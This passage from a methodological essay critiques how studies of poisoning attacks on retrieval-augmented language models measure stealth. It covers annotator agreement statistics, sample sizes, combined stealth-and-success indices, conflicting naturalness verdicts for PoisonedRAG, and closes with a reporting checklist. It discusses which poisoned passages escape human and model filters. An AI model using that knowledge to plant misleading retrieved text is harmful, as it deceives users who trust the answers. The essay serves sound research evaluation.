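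Alpha depends on which texts are in the study. Qian reports an alpha of 0.74 across all 600 documents, without saying which of the four ratings it describes. If it describes suspiciousness, the differences between the kinds of text could account for the whole value, because average ratings range from 1.42 for benign passages to 4.24 for word strings. Annotators whose ratings scattered at random around the average for each kind, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, would also reach 0.74, even though they didn't agree at all about which hybrids look worse than others. A separate alpha for the hybrids would be much more useful.

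### When nearly every rating is the same

Kappa can also be low when annotators agree almost all the time. Song and colleagues had three annotators judge whether the reasoning in a system's answer was natural. On factual questions, the annotators judged it natural 90% of the time for ReGENT, the attack that replaces words, but kappa was only 0.56. Kappa was 0.80 and 0.82 for the two kinds of planted instruction, which looked less natural.

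The published percentages are precise enough to work out what happened. ReGENT's 17 cases produced 46 "natural" judgements and 5 "unnatural" ones. A kappa of 0.56 fits only one pattern:

- in 14 cases, all three annotators answered "natural"
- in one case, all three answered "unnatural"
- in two cases, the vote was two to one for "natural"

Each case has three pairs of annotators. All three pairs agree when the vote is unanimous, and one pair agrees when it is split. With 15 of the 17 cases unanimous, 47 of the 51 pairs agree, or 92%. The same calculation also gives 15 unanimous cases for the planted instructions.

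| Attack | Judged natural | Pairs that agree | Chance agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 46 of 51 | 92% | 82% | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Plain instruction | 37 of 51 | 92% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Hijacking instruction | 18 of 51 | 92% | 54% | 0.83 | 0.86 |

(The reconstructed kappa in the last row is 0.01 higher than the published one.) The annotators agreed equally often about all three attacks, and only the agreement expected by chance differed. When 90% of judgements are "natural", two people choosing at random in that proportion would agree 82% of the time, which leaves only 18 percentage points for agreement above chance.

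*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) has a more extreme case. Two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models, but kappa was 0.00. On another question they agreed on all 14, and the reported kappa was again 0.00. If every score was the same, that second value is meaningless, because the formula divides zero by zero.

When nearly all ratings are the same, kappa can depend heavily on a single case. On stance questions, ReGENT got 143 "natural" judgements and 4 "unnatural" ones, with a kappa of 0.74. That kappa is consistent with all three annotators answering "unnatural" on one case and a single annotator doing so on another. If the four "unnatural" judgements had come from four different cases, kappa would have been about −0.03, and the share judged natural would still have been 97%.

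The last column of the table shows Gwet's AC1, which uses a different formula for chance agreement and stays high when one answer dominates. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes that some recent language-processing studies with very uneven classes report AC1 alongside kappa. Researchers disagree about whether AC1 is the better measure. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes Gwet's objection that kappa treats every rating as if the rater had assigned it at random. It also quotes the opposing view that reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the subjects are very similar.

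The annotators almost always gave the same answer, and AC1 reflects that. But at most three of the 17 cases gave them any reason to depart from the majority answer, so the data contain little evidence that they can recognise unnatural reasoning. The low kappa reflects this limitation, and replacing it with AC1 because AC1 is higher would hide the problem. The three-line list of votes is more informative than either coefficient.

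### Seventeen cases are not 51

The 51 judgements also aren't independent. A strange answer will tend to look strange to all three annotators, so the second and third judgements of a case add less information than the first. If we treat the kappa of 0.56 as the correlation between judgements of the same case, the 51 judgements give about as much information as 24 independent ones (51 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56)). This widens the 95% interval for the share judged natural from 79–96% to roughly 72–97%.

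The comparison between attacks is just as fragile. Replaced words scored 90% and plain instructions 73%, a difference of nine judgements that three cases with unanimous votes could account for.

Song and colleagues used only cases in which all three attacks had succeeded, which creates a separate problem that more annotators wouldn't solve. When three such different attacks all work, the system may have had little evidence for the right answer, so nothing in its reasoning would conflict with the false one. Qian describes the opposite case, where the language model's own knowledge overrode planted text about well-established constants such as the speed of light. An attack that succeeds despite some conflicting evidence might produce much more awkward reasoning.

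ReGENT had 45 successes on factual questions, so annotators left about 28 unjudged. If they had found the reasoning natural in 70% of judgements on those 28, the figure for all 45 would be about 78%. Annotators could instead judge a random sample of each attack's successes, and the researchers could report the shared cases separately.

Computing time can also limit how many cases a study includes. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared seven attacks, mostly on 100 questions from each dataset. They tested the ContentPoison attack on only 20, because all 100 would have taken about 768 hours on a graphics processor. Its result is therefore much less certain than the others in the same table.

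### Scores that combine stealth with success

Some papers merge how well an attack works and how natural its text looks into a single number. Qian's index is:

(retrieval rate × attack success rate) ÷ ln(perplexity + 1)

The retrieval rate is the share of questions for which the poisoned passage appeared among the top ten results. Qian's own attack had a retrieval rate of 84.6%, an attack success rate of 57.5% and an average perplexity of 32.4. The index is the product of the two rates (4,864.5) divided by the natural logarithm of perplexity plus one (ln 33.4, or 3.51), which gives 1,386.

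If the same attack produced word noise with a perplexity of 847.2, the average for Zhong and colleagues' word strings, and worked just as well, the divisor would rise only to 6.74, less than double its original value. The index would be 721, still higher than the 629 that Qian reports for PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues' attack. Human readers saw a far bigger difference, flagging 14.7% of the hybrids and 83.3% of the word strings.

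The logarithm gives perplexity too little influence on the index. Halving the index requires squaring perplexity plus one, which means perplexity has to rise to about 1,115. Retrieval has too much influence. A passage normally has to be retrieved before it can change an answer, so the success rate already reflects the retrieval rate, and multiplying the two counts retrieval twice. If an attack's passages were retrieved half as often, its success rate would also fall by about half, and the index would drop to about a quarter.

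Chen and colleagues avoid some of these problems by scoring attacks on seven separate dimensions. One combines several measures of success, and another is the average GPT-2 perplexity of the poisoned documents. They rescale perplexity across the attacks in the comparison and subtract the result from 1, so that higher is better. With separate scores, a reader can see when an attack is effective but produces garbled text.

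A rescaled score depends on which attacks are in the comparison. The paper doesn't give the exact formula, so the table applies the usual one to Qian's perplexity figures, subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range. Joint-GCG is an attack that optimises text for the retriever and the language model together.

| Attack | Perplexity | Qian's index | Rescaled score, all five attacks | Rescaled score without the word strings |
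|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word strings | 847.2 | 412 | 0.00 | – |
| PoisonedRAG | 412.6 | 629 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Joint-GCG | 156.3 | 1,008 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| GASLITE | 38.6 | 921 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Fluent hybrids | 32.4 | 1,386 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Leaving the word strings out of the comparison lowers PoisonedRAG's score from 0.53 to 0, although its text is the same. The hybrids get a perfect score in both columns because they have the lowest perplexity of the attacks, even though annotators flagged them twice as often as benign passages. Adding benign text to the comparison would at least show how far each attack is from ordinary writing.

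Success rates also depend on the setting. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the readable version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 74% of questions when it was the only attack, but won only 8% of contests in which other attackers targeted the same question. An index that includes the success rate would fall by almost 90% between the two settings, even if every passage read the same.

A more useful combined figure would be the number of passages that changed the answer and that readers did not flag. Separate averages can't provide this number, because the passages that changed the answer may be the same ones that readers flagged.

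### One attack, opposite verdicts

PoisonedRAG's published naturalness scores seem to contradict each other. Chaturvedi and colleagues gave its passages 3 out of 3, while Qian's annotators flagged 56.7% of them. One study used a language model as the judge and the other used people, but that isn't the main reason the results differ.

Chaturvedi and colleagues' appendix shows that they tested the readable version of the attack, not the one that opens with garbled text. They had a language model write up to 100 words supporting the false answer, then added the question.

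Qian doesn't name the version of PoisonedRAG, but three details suggest it was the garbled one. The passages had high perplexity, and each took about 12 minutes to produce, which is a long time for a language model to write a short paragraph. A table of attack features also lists PoisonedRAG as not supporting settings where the attacker can't see inside the retriever, and only the garbled version needs that access.

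Scores from other studies fit this explanation.

| Study | Judge | Result for PoisonedRAG | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | GPT-4o, three yes/no questions | 3 out of 3 | Readable |
| MIRAGE | GPT-4o mini, pass/fail filter | 1.1% flagged | Probably readable |
| PARADOX | GPT-4, rating from 1 to 5 | 2.83 to 4.30, by question set | Readable |
| Qian | GPT-4, pass/fail filter | 71.4% flagged | Probably garbled |
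| Qian | Ten annotators | 56.7% flagged | Probably garbled |

The most informative comparison is between the two pass/fail filters, which both used OpenAI models, yet one flagged 1.1% of the passages and the other 71.4%. The prompts and collections also differed, but a gap that large most likely comes from the text. The PARADOX scores vary a good deal with the question set, even for the readable version.

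Success rates are also hard to compare. Zou and colleagues reported 97% with five passages per question, and counted a success whenever the false answer appeared in the output. Qian used one passage per question, had GPT-4 judge whether the output endorsed the false answer, and got 48.2%. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested reworded questions on three collections and got 28.6%, 66.7% and 4.8%. These figures may all be correct, but they should not be compared with naturalness scores from different papers.

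### What a study should report

A study of how poisoned passages look to readers should report:

- the exact version of each attack, with several complete passages of every kind, including benign ones
- how many passages the researchers produced, how many they discarded and why, and whether they kept only successful attacks
- who the annotators were, what the researchers told them, the wording of each question, and how many people judged each passage
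- the number of passages flagged out of the total, for benign text and for each kind of poisoned text, with the rule for combining ratings
- the smallest gap that would matter and the sample size needed to detect it, both fixed before the ratings began
- an interval for the gap between poisoned and benign text that treats judgements of the same passage as related
- the margin and result of an equivalence test, if the paper calls the passages indistinguishable or imperceptible
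- agreement for each kind of text separately, with the raw votes beside any coefficient
- the model that computed perplexity, and its scores for benign passages from the same source
- naturalness and attack success as separate results, plus the number of passages that changed the answer without any reader flagging them
- the individual ratings, with names removed, so that other researchers can recalculate all of this
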